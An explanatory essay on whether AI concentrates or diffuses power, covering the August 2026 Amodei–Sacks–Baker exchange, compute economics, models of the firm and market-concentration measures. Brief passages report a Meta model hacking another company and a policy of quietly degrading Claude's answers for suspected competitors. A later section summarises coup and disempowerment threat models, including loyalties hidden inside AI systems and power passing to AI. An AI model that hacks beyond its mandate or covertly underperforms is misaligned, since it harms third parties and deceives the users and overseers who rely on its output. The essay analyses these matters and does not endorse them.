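# How the centralization and diffusion camps read the AI record of 2020–2026

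## The two camps and the record they dispute

Since 2020, a handful of companies have trained the most capable AI models, in data centers that few organizations can afford. Over the same period, more than a billion people have started using AI products, and developers, many of them Chinese, have released strong models that anyone can download. Researchers, investors and executives disagree about how to interpret this record. The *centralization camp* sees it as evidence that AI structurally concentrates power. The *diffusion camp* sees it as evidence that AI's capability and benefits spread widely unless policy prevents it.

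### The exchange of August 2026

The two readings clashed in August 2026 over a rumor. Gavin Baker, a technology investor, said on the podcast *All-In* that people he trusted had heard Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Baker dropped the story after an Anthropic engineer, Sholto Douglas, also denied it, according to Xataka's *La IA tiende a concentrar el poder*, a Spanish account of the posts. But he maintained that Amodei keeps describing AI as dangerous enough to need regulation, and that regulation would concentrate it in a few chosen companies and politicians. The alternative, he wrote, was to distribute it widely.

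*Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) dates Amodei's long social media reply to Saturday, August 15. In it, he called Baker's alternative "a false choice". He argued that fair institutions can spread power, just as a stuffy court system protects weak people better than mob justice does. He pointed to SB 53, a California law on frontier AI that Anthropic supported and that, by his account, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. Amodei attributed concentration to the scaling laws rather than regulation, calling AI "*structurally* a technology that tends to concentrate power". He wrote that models anyone can download help a little but mostly move power toward whoever owns the most chips.

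David Sacks, who co-hosts *All-In* and used to be President Trump's AI czar, replied on August 17 with a nine-point post. He wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks's own side thinks it is "too powerful to centralize". He called the agency that Amodei's proposals imply a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers and are known for long queues. 高 (2026), in *分散还是集中？* ("Disperse or concentrate?"), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, adds that Sacks said critics like him had never opposed all regulation. They object to an industry writing rules that keep its rivals out, which the economist George Stigler described as regulatory capture.

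Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta for years, sided with Baker, though only secondhand summaries of his reply were available for this report. According to a Japanese digest by TechFeed, LeCun, Baker and Sacks all hold that concentration is the danger and diffusion is the safeguard. The digest also reports that Baker declared the debate over because nearly every major company except Anthropic had signed a letter supporting open models.

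### Compute, scaling laws, open weights, distillation

Compute is the computing capacity used to train and run a model. Engineers measure it in chip operations (FLOP) for a single training run and in gigawatts of electric power for a data center. Every use of a model takes compute, so a model that is free to download still costs its user money to run.

Scaling laws are measured regularities by which models improve predictably as compute and data grow. In January 2020 a group at OpenAI, with Amodei among the authors, reported training language models of many sizes and recording the loss of each, a number for how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text. The loss fell along a smooth curve as training compute rose, roughly

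L ∝ C^(−0.05)

where L is the loss and C the compute. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11 percent. The next cut of that proportion takes ten times as much compute again. Later work changed the recommended balance between model size and data, but the general pattern survived: the return on spending is fairly predictable, and each further step costs far more than the last.

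A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, often many billions of them. The owner of a closed model keeps them and sells access through an online service. The owner of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model, and the owner can't take it back. *Open for Business* (2023) describes openness as a long gradient, from systems that expose a single component to systems that others can fully inspect, reuse and extend. It also points out that building any of them takes specialized and costly resources that a few large technology companies hold. An open-weight release includes the trained model but usually not the training data, and never the data center.

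Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which costs far less than training from scratch. Labs distill their own models to make cheap versions, but distilling someone else's model is disputed. The Trump administration has weighed sanctions against Chinese labs that it accuses of taking American research this way, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic adopted a policy that could quietly worsen Claude's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system, then reversed course after researchers objected. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski presents that episode as a warning in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*.

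### Three questions in one quarrel

Baker's alternative bundles together three questions that have separate answers:

- Is power over AI gathering in few hands?
- If it is, what makes it gather?
- What should governments do?

Baker treated regulation as the cause of concentration, and from there his policy follows in one step: don't regulate. Amodei said that power gathers anyway. If he is right, leaving AI alone will not disperse it, but it doesn't follow that his rules would. For that he needs a further claim, that public bodies can bind the largest labs without also sheltering them from competition, and the court analogy and the exemptions in SB 53 are there to support it. Most of what Sacks wrote attacks this further claim. His line about distributing and centralizing compares two policies and contains no statement about whether power is in fact concentrating. Amodei did make such a statement,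 and attached no market share or compute figure to it. (The arguments about causes have their own literature, from scaling laws on one side to the economics of past technologies on the other.)

Even the factual question is ambiguous, because "power" can mean developing the strongest models, running the service through which people reach them, or deciding what they are used for. These can move in opposite directions. If five companies build every leading model and a billion people use those models for their own purposes, development has become concentrated but everyday control has not. Someone counting developers and someone counting users can then reach opposite conclusions while accepting each other's numbers. Those billion users also do not necessarily share in the profits or have any say over which models a company builds or withdraws.

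### Who belongs where

Sorting the speakers by policy, with supporters of open models on one side and supporters of regulation on the other, can hide agreement about the record. The TechFeed digest sorts them this way in a small table, which leaves Amodei alone on his side. Konwinski wants openness, so this sorting would group him with Sacks and Baker, yet he describes the record almost as Amodei does. He writes that training a new frontier model costs billions, that universities cannot get access to the state-of-the-art systems their own research made possible, and that a few closed labs hold the best models, the largest clusters of chips and much of the talent. He calls the result a "permissioned frontier". Believers in diffusion often cite the internet as a precedent, but Konwinski describes its history as a near miss. In his account, telecom and computing incumbents had every incentive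 to close the network, and it stayed open because particular people made particular decisions.

Another reason to sort people into camps by their reading of the record, rather than by the policies they favor, is that evidence can count against a reading. If dozens of independent companies were training frontier models in 2030, the centralization camp would have been wrong about something, whatever laws its members had asked for. Market shares and compute estimates cannot refute a preference for licensing agencies or open weights in the same way.

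| Speaker | Is power gathering in few hands? | Cause named | Remedy | Camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Yes | Scaling laws | Rules that bind the largest labs hardest | Centralization |
| AI Now Institute | Yes | Big Tech's hold on data, compute, talent and routes to revenue | Reject the industry's path; antitrust and democratic control | Centralization |
| Konwinski | Yes | Cost of frontier work, incentives of a few organizations | A well-funded open research commons | Centralization |
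| Baker | Mainly if regulation makes it | Regulation | Open models, few restrictions | Diffusion |
| LeCun | Some governments and firms are trying | Closed models, export bans | Open models | Diffusion |
| Zuckerberg | It is the biggest risk | Trust in one benevolent power | Spread the technology | Diffusion, probably |
| Sacks | No in 2025; a threat from Anthropic in 2026 | Regulatory capture, and market dominance | No approval agency | Diffusion, with a foot outside |
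| Narayanan and Kapoor | A risk to guard against | Institutions and policy, more than the models | Resilience, not restriction | Diffusion, straddling |

The AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies the social effects of AI, states the centralization reading directly in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*, which calls AI "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech". But it attributes that concentration to the structure of the industry. It says the belief that bigger models are better suits companies that already hold the data, the chips and the customers, and that a different industry could have built AI differently. AI Now is also dismissive of the risks that worry Amodei. It argues that talk of existential risk is often remote from people's material lives and helps to hide how the industry works against working families. AI Now and Amodei can therefore each regard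 the other as part of the problem, although both belong to the centralization camp.

*Artificial Power* described a bubble in which AI companies lose money on every user they gain, with no profitable use in sight. By August 2026, according to Kahn, Bloomberg was reporting positive adjusted operating income at Anthropic. That weakens the forecast of a collapse but not the claim about concentration. It may even strengthen that claim slightly, since AI Now listed Anthropic and OpenAI among the key players in 2025.

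Sacks is harder to place in one camp than his slogan suggests. In August 2025 he said that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong and described a decentralized market, listing vigorous competition first among his reasons (Fortune, 2025). In May 2026, according to a Shortform summary of *All-In*, he compared Anthropic's growth to Standard Oil's and said that a company with 80 percent of its market is functionally a monopoly. The summary's dates are unreliable elsewhere, so its wording deserves some caution. Sacks connects the two positions by saying that talk of safety is a cover for policies that entrench the leader. But Standard Oil gained its market share without the help of a safety regulator. If Anthropic could reach 80 percent through customer demand alone, Sacks's own comparison would support the centralization camp.

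*Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive published the essay in August 2026, days after a Meta model had hacked another company. He probably belongs with the diffusion camp, although the headline alone would put him beside Amodei. According to Xataka, Baker borrowed the essay's line that betting everything on one benevolent concentrated power has not historically led to safe or positive results. That line warns against a choice someone might make, and doesn't claim that the technology will concentrate power on its own. LeCun belongs to the diffusion camp more clearly. After Washington restricted exports of Anthropic's strongest models in June 2026, he compared the move to banning the printing press and predicted that it would have no great effect, in part because many Chinese models are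 open, TechCentral.ie reports.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay on AI as a "normal technology" that its economic effects will take decades because organizations change slowly, even when models improve quickly. That puts them in the diffusion camp on pace. They also list concentration of power among AI's serious risks and worry that restricting access to models would make it worse. These positions are compatible, because a technology can take forty years to reach every office while a few firms collect most of the money. On the risk of concentration, they are closer to Konwinski than to the Sacks of 2025.

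### What the speakers sell

Nearly everyone in the August exchange stood to gain or lose money by its outcome.

Anthropic sells access to closed models, and good free models put pressure on its prices. Its revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026, more than seven times the pace at the end of 2025, according to the Bloomberg report that Kahn cites. Investors valued it at $965 billion in May, and it is preparing to go public. Fortune reports that it also gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political fund that favors AI regulation and opposes funds backed by OpenAI's investors. Amodei maintains that his proposals hurt Anthropic because they slow the leaders and exempt the companies catching up. The text of the rules gives his claim some support. Critics answer that an incumbent with a large policy staff can handle rules that a start-up cannot. The exchange does not settle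 which effect is larger.

His worry at least predates the quarrel. In February 2026 he said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had become concentrated in a few AI companies, "almost overnight, almost by accident" (quoted in Fortune 2026). Dave Karpf, a scholar of media and politics, is willing to accept that such concern is genuine but is unmoved by it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that the proposal to slow the race comes from the head of the company that is winning.

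Baker is managing partner and chief investment officer of Atreides Management, an investment firm, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?*. One of his complaints about Amodei was that gloomy talk feeds the local opposition that holds up data centers, which is on its face a commercial concern. Sacks is a venture capitalist whose firm was an early investor in SpaceX, Palantir, Uber and Airbnb, PYMNTS reports. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, also controls xAI, which competes directly with Anthropic, but the early investment doesn't prove that Sacks's firm still has a stake in SpaceX. Sacks also co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, so he argues about regulation both as an investor and as someone with access to the people who would write it.

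Meta earns its money from advertising, so Zuckerberg has less revenue to lose than Amodei by giving models away. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and now has his own company, AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to the large language models that the frontier labs sell. Konwinski co-founded the data company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity. He also backs a nonprofit that funds academic computing research, which is similar to the research commons he asks for. AI Now sells no AI product. Narayanan and Kapoor have university posts, as well as a book and a newsletter whose readers want skepticism about AI.

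Commercial interest predicts some of these positions but not others. Google and OpenAI both signed the July letter defending open models. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), this left Anthropic alone in defending the closed-model business that all three companies still depend on. Amodei did not sign, but he denied ever seeking a ban and called less capable open models a public good.

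### Events both camps accept

The speakers agree that the following events happened but disagree about what they add up to, and each camp has events it prefers to cite. Two of these came a day apart in January 2025. The diffusion camp cites the release of a strong Chinese model that was free to download, and the centralization camp cites the announcement of the largest data-center plan to that date. Both camps accept that Kimi K3, a Chinese model from 2026, came close to the American frontier, but they don't agree on what that shows. If it got there partly by distillation, it is weaker evidence of what an independent developer can do without a frontier lab to learn from.

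- January 2020: OpenAI researchers, Amodei among them, publish the scaling-laws paper.
- June 2020: OpenAI opens GPT-3 to outside developers, who can query the model on its servers but never receive the weights.
- November 30, 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT to the public, free of charge.
- March 2023: The weights of LLaMA, a model that Meta had shared only with approved researchers, leak online.
- January 20, 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight model that comes close to OpenAI's o1 on reasoning benchmarks.
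- January 21, 2025: OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centers.
- June 2026: The US Commerce Department restricts exports of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic shuts off Fable 5 for all users worldwide, as *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* recounts; the restriction proves temporary.
- July 2026: After the debut of Kimi K3, which Axios describes as approaching US frontier performance at a fraction of the cost, dozens of companies sign the letter defending open-weight models.
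- By August 2, 2026: Amodei and other AI leaders sign "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to back international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, as Willison (2026) reports.
- August 2026: Bloomberg reports Anthropic's revenue pace of $65 billion a year, up from $47 billion in May.
- September 12–13, 2026: Amodei publishes the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", with a three-part plan for slowing AI development. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX respond favorably, Karpf notes.

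## Why each camp expects concentration or spread

Most arguments for concentration start from what a model costs to produce, who can pay for it, and how much more the best model earns than the second best. Most arguments for spread start from what happens after a model exists, when rivals copy it and organizations work out what to do with it. The two sets of arguments overlap less than one would think from the August quarrel, and several of them could be true together.

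### How a small lead could grow

In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (Dwarkesh Podcast, August 2026), the host Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel (no relation), founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, discussed the production side and named four mechanisms that favor whoever is ahead. Neither likes the conclusion, which Dylan Patel called "scary as hell". His firm sells research on chips and data centers, so he has a commercial interest in people believing that the build-out matters.

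One mechanism is economies of scale in training. A lab pays once to teach a model a skill, which the model can then use with every user, whereas an accounting firm has to train each accountant. The more users a lab has, the less each must pay toward training.

A shortage of compute adds to the leading lab's advantage. Suppose two labs each rent a megawatt for a year at the same price. The lab with the better model can charge more for what its megawatt produces. It can then outbid the other lab for the next megawatt, use the proceeds to train a better model, and bid again. At some price, the weaker lab does better by renting its chips to the leader than by running its own model on them. Dwarkesh Patel thinks this has already started and gives SpaceX as an example.

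This works only while the shortage lasts. Even then, the leader doesn't keep the whole gain, because its suppliers raise their prices. SpaceX built capacity before it had a customer and then, by Dylan Patel's figures, rented it out at two to three times the usual rate. Memory chip makers also raised their prices quickly. But there are few of these suppliers, so the money they take from the labs may still be concentrated in a few companies.

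Dwarkesh Patel said that if models improve through the work they do for customers, the most widely used model gets the most experience. Narayanan, on the diffusion side, uses nearly the same premise. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides hosted by the World Bank, he argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing, so its progress depends on how fast people adopt it. His example is self-driving, which took decades. Both could be right, in which case the leader would collect most of the experience, but only as fast as people adopted AI.

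The last mechanism is recursive self-improvement. If the best model is also the best AI researcher, its owner's models improve faster than everyone else's, and the gap can widen even if the owner gains no customers. Dwarkesh Patel finds the growth in AI labor alarming even without this loop. He estimates that compute at the frontier labs grows four- to fivefold a year while the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold, so the number of AI workers a lab can run at that level rises about tenfold a year. A lab with the equivalent of 10 million workers this year would have a billion two years later. He added that today's models are not yet good enough to do full jobs, so this matters less for now.

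Dylan Patel doubted that value would concentrate in the labs, saying that users have kept most of it so far. He thinks Jane Street, a trading firm that also sponsors the podcast, earns far more from the labs' models than the labs earn from Jane Street. Dwarkesh Patel answered that the labs are moving compute from customers to their own research, which only makes sense if they expect it to be worth more there. Dylan Patel gave way and called his own point "my cope". He may have conceded too quickly, since the labs could be wrong about the value of their research.

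His other reason was political. Labs that hold back their best models, for safety or because a government tells them to, earn less per megawatt and can bid less for compute, while Chinese developers of open models carry on. He therefore expects regulation to slow centralization, whereas Baker claims that regulation causes it.

### A worked example

How much the economies of scale matter depends on what the users are sharing. Each user costs a lab

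c = F/n + s

where F is the yearly bill for research and training, n is the number of users, and s is the cost of the compute that serves one user for a year.

Dylan Patel says OpenAI had about 2 gigawatts of compute at the start of 2026. He prices compute at roughly $10–15 million per megawatt and says labs have put about 60 percent of it into research and training and 40 percent into serving users. At $12 million per megawatt a year, a lab with 2 gigawatts would spend $24 billion a year on compute, including $14.4 billion on research and training (F). If it had 200 million users, an invented number, serving each one would cost $48 a year. These figures leave out staff, data and all other non-compute costs.

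| | Users | Research and training | Per user | Serving, per user | Total per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 200 million | $14.4 billion | $72 | $48 | $120 |
| Small lab, same research | 10 million | $14.4 billion | $1,440 | $48 | $1,488 |
| Follower that copies | 10 million | $0.72 billion | $72 | $48 | $120 |
| Host of an open-weight model | 10 million | none | $0 | $48 | $48 |

The small lab would have to charge each user about twelve times as much as the leader, and almost all of that difference comes from research. According to Dylan Patel, the main training run for Anthropic's Mythos took less than 200 megawatts for about two months. At the same price, that run would cost at most $400 million, or $2 for each of the leader's users and $40 for each of the small lab's. A small lab could afford the run, but not all the experiments the leader used to decide which run to do.

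The follower skips most of them. It reads published papers, hires people who know what worked, trains on the leader's outputs, and gets most of the capability for one-twentieth of the cost. Its cost per user then matches the leader's, because its research bill and its user base are both one-twentieth the size. It would need about 100 megawatts in total. Dylan Patel puts the leading Chinese labs other than ByteDance at 100–200 megawatts, and he thinks their models are not that far behind, at least in public perception. That makes the example plausible, but the one-twentieth figure is an assumption.

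A company that only hosts an open-weight model doesn't pay for research. Dylan Patel says such a company can get a rack of chips, download the weights of Kimi, install free serving software, and list the service on a marketplace. He says it will earn more than the compute costs.

The outcome depends on how much users will pay for the difference between the original and the copy. To cover its research, the leader needs each user to pay $72 a year more than the $48 a host charges for the copy. Dylan Patel says Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million for each megawatt it uses to serve customers. At that rate, our imaginary leader would take in $40 billion, or $200 per user, and have plenty to reinvest. At $30 million per megawatt, the low end of his estimate for labs today, it would take in $24 billion and just break even. The difference between the models may be worth nothing to someone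 tidying up emails and millions to a trading firm. The leader pulls away if the best model keeps doing profitable jobs that the second best can't, but it loses the mass market if the copy is good enough for most work.

Both sides of the example have a weakness. Training bills keep growing, so the leader must keep adding users to hold its cost per user steady. If it triples its research spending and gains no users, the $72 becomes $216, and under the scaling laws each such increase brings a smaller improvement. Imitation, in turn, depends on someone building the original model. If copies push the leader's income below its costs, existing capability spreads but nobody pays for the next frontier model. And if the leader keeps its best model to itself, imitators have no outputs to distill. Dylan Patel asked why Anthropic, in a fast takeoff, wouldn't keep its best model six months ahead of what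 it sells.

### When local knowledge can travel

A separate argument concerns the companies that use AI rather than those that make it. It starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because people on the spot hold the necessary knowledge and much of it can't be written down. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask what happens if AI can write it down.

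Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use the property-rights theory of the firm. Contracts can't cover every eventuality, so whoever owns an asset decides what happens to it in the cases the contract leaves out. Ownership also gives people something to fall back on if a deal breaks down, which gives them more reason to put in effort that no contract could specify. In the paper's example of a café chain, a manager who owns her store and ovens gains from learning the neighborhood's tastes even if she later falls out with headquarters. If headquarters owns the store and ovens, she has less reason to make the effort.

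The model has two managers and a headquarters, and two numbers do most of the work:

- λ (at least 1) is the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs all the assets together.
- α (between 0 and 1) is the share of the value of her effort that a manager could realize alone with her own asset, compared with working alongside headquarters.

The parties split what they produce by the Shapley value, which pays each of them the average of what they add over every order in which they could join. One part of a manager's incentive is the same whoever owns the assets. The part that differs is λ/6 under central ownership and 1/6 + α/2 under local ownership, so central ownership gives the manager the stronger incentive when

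λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has at least as much incentive when it owns everything, so this condition is enough to make centralization more efficient. If a manager can realize half the value alone (α = 0.5), the condition is met when coordination multiplies the value of effort by more than 2.5.

Now suppose each café is useless without its manager's knowledge, which she can't pass on. When headquarters bargains with one manager, the other café adds nothing, because the person who knows how to run it is absent. The coordination gain therefore disappears and local ownership is better, which is Hayek's result. If AI turns the knowledge into data that headquarters can own, the gain returns and the condition above applies again.

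Headquarters also has to be able to think about all those cafés at once. With N cafés, of which it can process only K, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N+1)/(N−1))

For 100 cafés and α = 0.5, a headquarters that can handle 20 of them needs λ above about 7.6. If AI lets it handle all 100, λ only needs to be above about 1.5.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find the early evidence largely consistent with this. In the 1980s the Mrs. Fields cookie chain used a central computer system to tell each store when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart moved stocking decisions from store managers to its head office. The market share of the four largest American retailers rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent today. Nearly all of this evidence concerns ordinary information technology. The one case with a language model in charge offers less support, since Anthropic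 had a model run a small shop and it failed to make a profit.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give reasons why centralization might be limited. Some knowledge is hard to codify, such as a customer's expression or a rare disease that hardly appears in the data. Signals take time to travel, so a Mars rover or a combat drone has to make its own decisions. Laws can require a human on the spot, and people may want a human judge. AI might also make headquarters' knowledge portable, which could be a large exception, since a café manager with the chain's expertise on her laptop may not need the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept this possibility but still expect the need for coordination to favor centralization where assets depend heavily on one another.

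The model assumes that managers can't strike deals with each other without headquarters. That is reasonable when 100 cafés would need thousands of separate agreements, but less so if AI agents can negotiate and monitor those agreements at almost no cost. Cheaper bargaining among equals is one thing the diffusion camp might hope for. The model predicts bigger chains and more concentrated industries, even if every chain runs the same free AI model. It gives no reason to expect the AI labs themselves to gain power.

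The economist Carl Benedikt Frey also starts from Hayek but reaches the opposite conclusion. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025), he argues that breakthroughs come from many people trying different things, and that central control works well only for refining what is already known. The Soviet Union put the first satellite in orbit, but its planned electronics center at Zelenograd could not match Silicon Valley's open competition. Japanese firms aimed about two-thirds of their research at improving processes, led in car manufacturing, and stalled when innovation moved to software. In the United States, antitrust action against IBM and AT&T opened markets to newcomers.

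Brynjolfsson and Hitzig disagree with Frey less than it seems, because they are writing about different kinds of knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask who should hold knowledge that already exists somewhere in the company. Frey is concerned with knowledge that nobody has yet, which a headquarters can't collect however good its software is. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also say that local decisions may work better in periods of turbulence and innovation.

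Frey argues partly that concentration would be bad, which doesn't show that it won't happen. His evidence from AI was also out of date. He pointed out that language models had grown 10,000-fold in scale from 2019 to 2024 and still scored about 5 percent on ARC, a test of reasoning puzzles, while leaner methods had passed 20 percent. But OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7 percent on the original ARC test in December 2024, months before his article appeared. Scale alone may not explain that jump, but one of the largest labs made it. A rich lab can also run many experiments itself, and Dylan Patel says that research takes up about half of a lab's compute. Frey's historical cases involve planners and protected firms, so we can't infer much from them about a few giants that compete hard with each other.

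### Rulers who need fewer people

A government also depends on people it doesn't fully control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this dependence explains much of why states serve their citizens. Besides votes, governments need taxes from workers, soldiers who will fight, and officials who will carry out decisions. Even a dictator has to keep the security forces loyal. States that wanted educated workers and motivated armies had reason to build schools and extend political rights.

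AI could weaken each of these ties. If AI systems produce most of the income, the treasury depends less on citizens' wages. Automated surveillance and weapons reduce the number of soldiers and police officers who might refuse an order. Software that drafts and applies the law takes discretion away from clerks and judges. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to a rentier state, which lives off oil or similar income and can ignore its taxpayers. Citizens could lose their leverage without anyone planning it, as each government automates to save money or because it fears falling behind its rivals.

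Power could also be concentrated deliberately. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a dictator could build a completely obedient force of drones and robots, and that an automated military could make coups easier for foreign enemies, people inside the companies that build it, or leaders already in office. A company or country with a temporary lead might also make it permanent by filing patents on an enormous scale or by shaping the rules while it has the influence. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined such coups at length in 2025. They worried most about AI workforces loyal to one leader, loyalties hidden inside systems that others trust, and a small group having sole access to the strongest capabilities, though only the last of these requires a concentrated AI industry.

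A ruler doesn't need the best model to watch a crowd or staff a tax office. If strong models are free to download, fifty governments can each rely less on their citizens without owning a frontier lab. Open models protect against a few companies controlling AI, but much less against a government using AI on its own population.

The political argument is weakest on how many people AI has to replace. A government that automates half its police still depends on the other half and on whoever maintains the machines, so most of the effect may come only when very few people are left who could refuse to cooperate. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the gradual scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues', for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. If unrest or a shortage of money interrupts that progress, citizens may recover some leverage before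 they lose it for good. The comparison with oil states is suggestive but also loose. Norway, which had strong institutions before it found oil, earns a great deal from it and remains a democracy.

Kulveit and colleagues don't fit neatly into the centralization camp either, because they explicitly consider the possibility that power passes from people to AI systems, with no small group of humans at the top.

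### The slow stages after invention

The diffusion camp's main theory is about how long a new method takes to affect society. Narayanan and Kapoor divide this process into four stages: invention, innovation, early adoption and adaptation. An example on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, applies the stages to law. Training a new language model is invention, building a better legal research tool on it is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion, which covers both early adoption and adaptation.

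Each stage is measured differently and slowed by different things. Benchmarks measure invention, which slows because researchers tend to herd around the same ideas. Innovation is measured by studies of whether products help people, and it is slowed by poor reliability. A model can pass the bar exam, but Narayanan points out that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. Surveys track early adoption, which takes time because people have to learn to use the technology. Adaptation shows up in economic statistics, usually late, because companies have to reorganize and legislators have to change laws. Factories had to reorganize in a similar way when they switched to electricity.

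Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system has its effects when someone deploys it, so the people who decide whether to use it also have power. A lab with a brilliant medical model still needs hospitals, insurers, regulators and courts to accept it, and each can refuse or set conditions. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they write that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so a model can't remove them by improving its own design. They cite air traffic control to show how long such limits can last. It still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks.

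They also warn against confusing deployment with diffusion. A company can release a new feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but most of them may ignore it for a year. Headline user counts are therefore weak evidence of how far AI has changed what people do, or of who gains from it.

Critics argue that slow effects would not make AI an ordinary technology. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but calls it a non sequitur to conclude from this that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor had, in a sense, already answered this by saying that "normal" describes how to treat AI and that they expect its effects to be profound. This makes their thesis easier to defend but harder to test, and they themselves say that many readers find it almost tautological.

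Slow adoption delays the money and influence from AI but leaves open who receives them. To conclude that it will also disperse power, one has to assume that customers can switch suppliers or that the institutions slowing adoption keep their right to refuse.

Some users can also skip the slow stages. A lab can use a new model in its own research the day training ends, without persuading any outside customer. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that outside bottlenecks would still limit the results, and in 2025 they judged AI researchers to be nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. But they concede in a footnote to AI as Normal Technology that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if anyone achieves it. A government that can order its ministries and police to adopt a system may not have to wait for anyone's consent, though it still has to train staff and deal with unreliable software.

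## How many companies lead, and how the count is made

The centralization camp expects a small lead to help a company pull further ahead, so the group of leading companies should shrink. If rivals copy quickly, the group should stay the same size or grow. Researchers have counted models, business deals, revenue and turns at the top of a benchmark index. Their counts range from nearly thirty equal-sized companies to three, mostly because they measured different things.

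### HHI and Gini in an invented market

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) adds up the squares of the market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²

If the shares are fractions, a monopoly scores 1. Antitrust agencies use percentages, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and two equal firms score 5,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it. Since 2023, American agencies have called a market above 1,800 highly concentrated, a threshold equivalent to between five and six equal firms.

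The Gini coefficient measures how unequal the firms are. It is 0 when they are all the same size and approaches 1 when one firm has nearly everything. If firms come in only two sizes, it is simply

G = s − p

where s is the share of the market that the large firms hold, and p is the share of firms that are large.

In an invented market of 100 firms, ten large ones hold 6 percent each and the other ninety split the remaining 40 percent evenly. The large firms add 10 × 6² = 360 points to the HHI and the small ones add about 18, for a total of about 378. The Gini is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50.

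If the market grows to 400 firms, with 20 large ones at 4 percent each and 380 small ones sharing the last 20 percent, the HHI falls because no firm has as large a share as the earlier leaders did. But the Gini jumps to 0.75, because the 380 small firms hold only about 0.05 percent each.

| Invented market | HHI | Equal firms | Gini | Share of the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 firms, 10 large | 378 | 26 | 0.50 | 60% |
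| 400 firms, 20 large | 321 | 31 | 0.75 | 81% |
| 2 firms of the same size | 5,000 | 2 | 0 | n/a |

A duopoly with equal shares has a Gini of zero, although its customers can choose between only two companies. A long tail of tiny firms raises the Gini but barely changes the HHI. The HHI is the better guide to whether a few companies hold power, as long as the shares measure something that gives a company power.

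### Counting models

Piyush Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the HHI for each layer of the AI supply chain, from models down to minerals, with figures as of July 2026. For developers, he used a database of notable and frontier models from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A developer's share is its share of the models released in a given year. The index for 2025 is about 490, the same as if roughly 20 developers had equal shares.

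The calculation counts every model once, so a company that releases five minor models weighs five times as much as one that releases a single model far ahead of the rest. The figure of 490 is good evidence that many organizations can build a notable model, but only weak evidence of which ones lead.

Akimitsu also grouped the same models by country. That index rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, far above the agencies' line. But he had only 23 models for 2026, through July, and he calls the figure provisional. In 2025 Chinese organizations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones 68, and those two shares alone give an index of about 4,040. So the rise to a little over 4,000 is based on more than a hundred models a year, and the rest of the rise is based on only 23. If each model belongs to one country, only a split of 16, 6 and 1 produces 5,539. If three of the 16 had come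 from the second-place country instead, the index would be about 4,700.

The other layers show what Akimitsu calls a gradient. Three cloud companies take 63 percent of revenue in their market, which has an HHI of 1,410. Usage of models on OpenRouter, a service that routes developers' requests to whichever model they choose, scores 1,149. Scores are higher in chip production. High-bandwidth memory, which sits next to an AI chip, comes from three firms and scores 4,174. Advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, scores 8,100 because TSMC does about 90 percent of it. Only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so that step scores 10,000. Akimitsu concludes that the public debate has focused on the least concentrated part of the industry.

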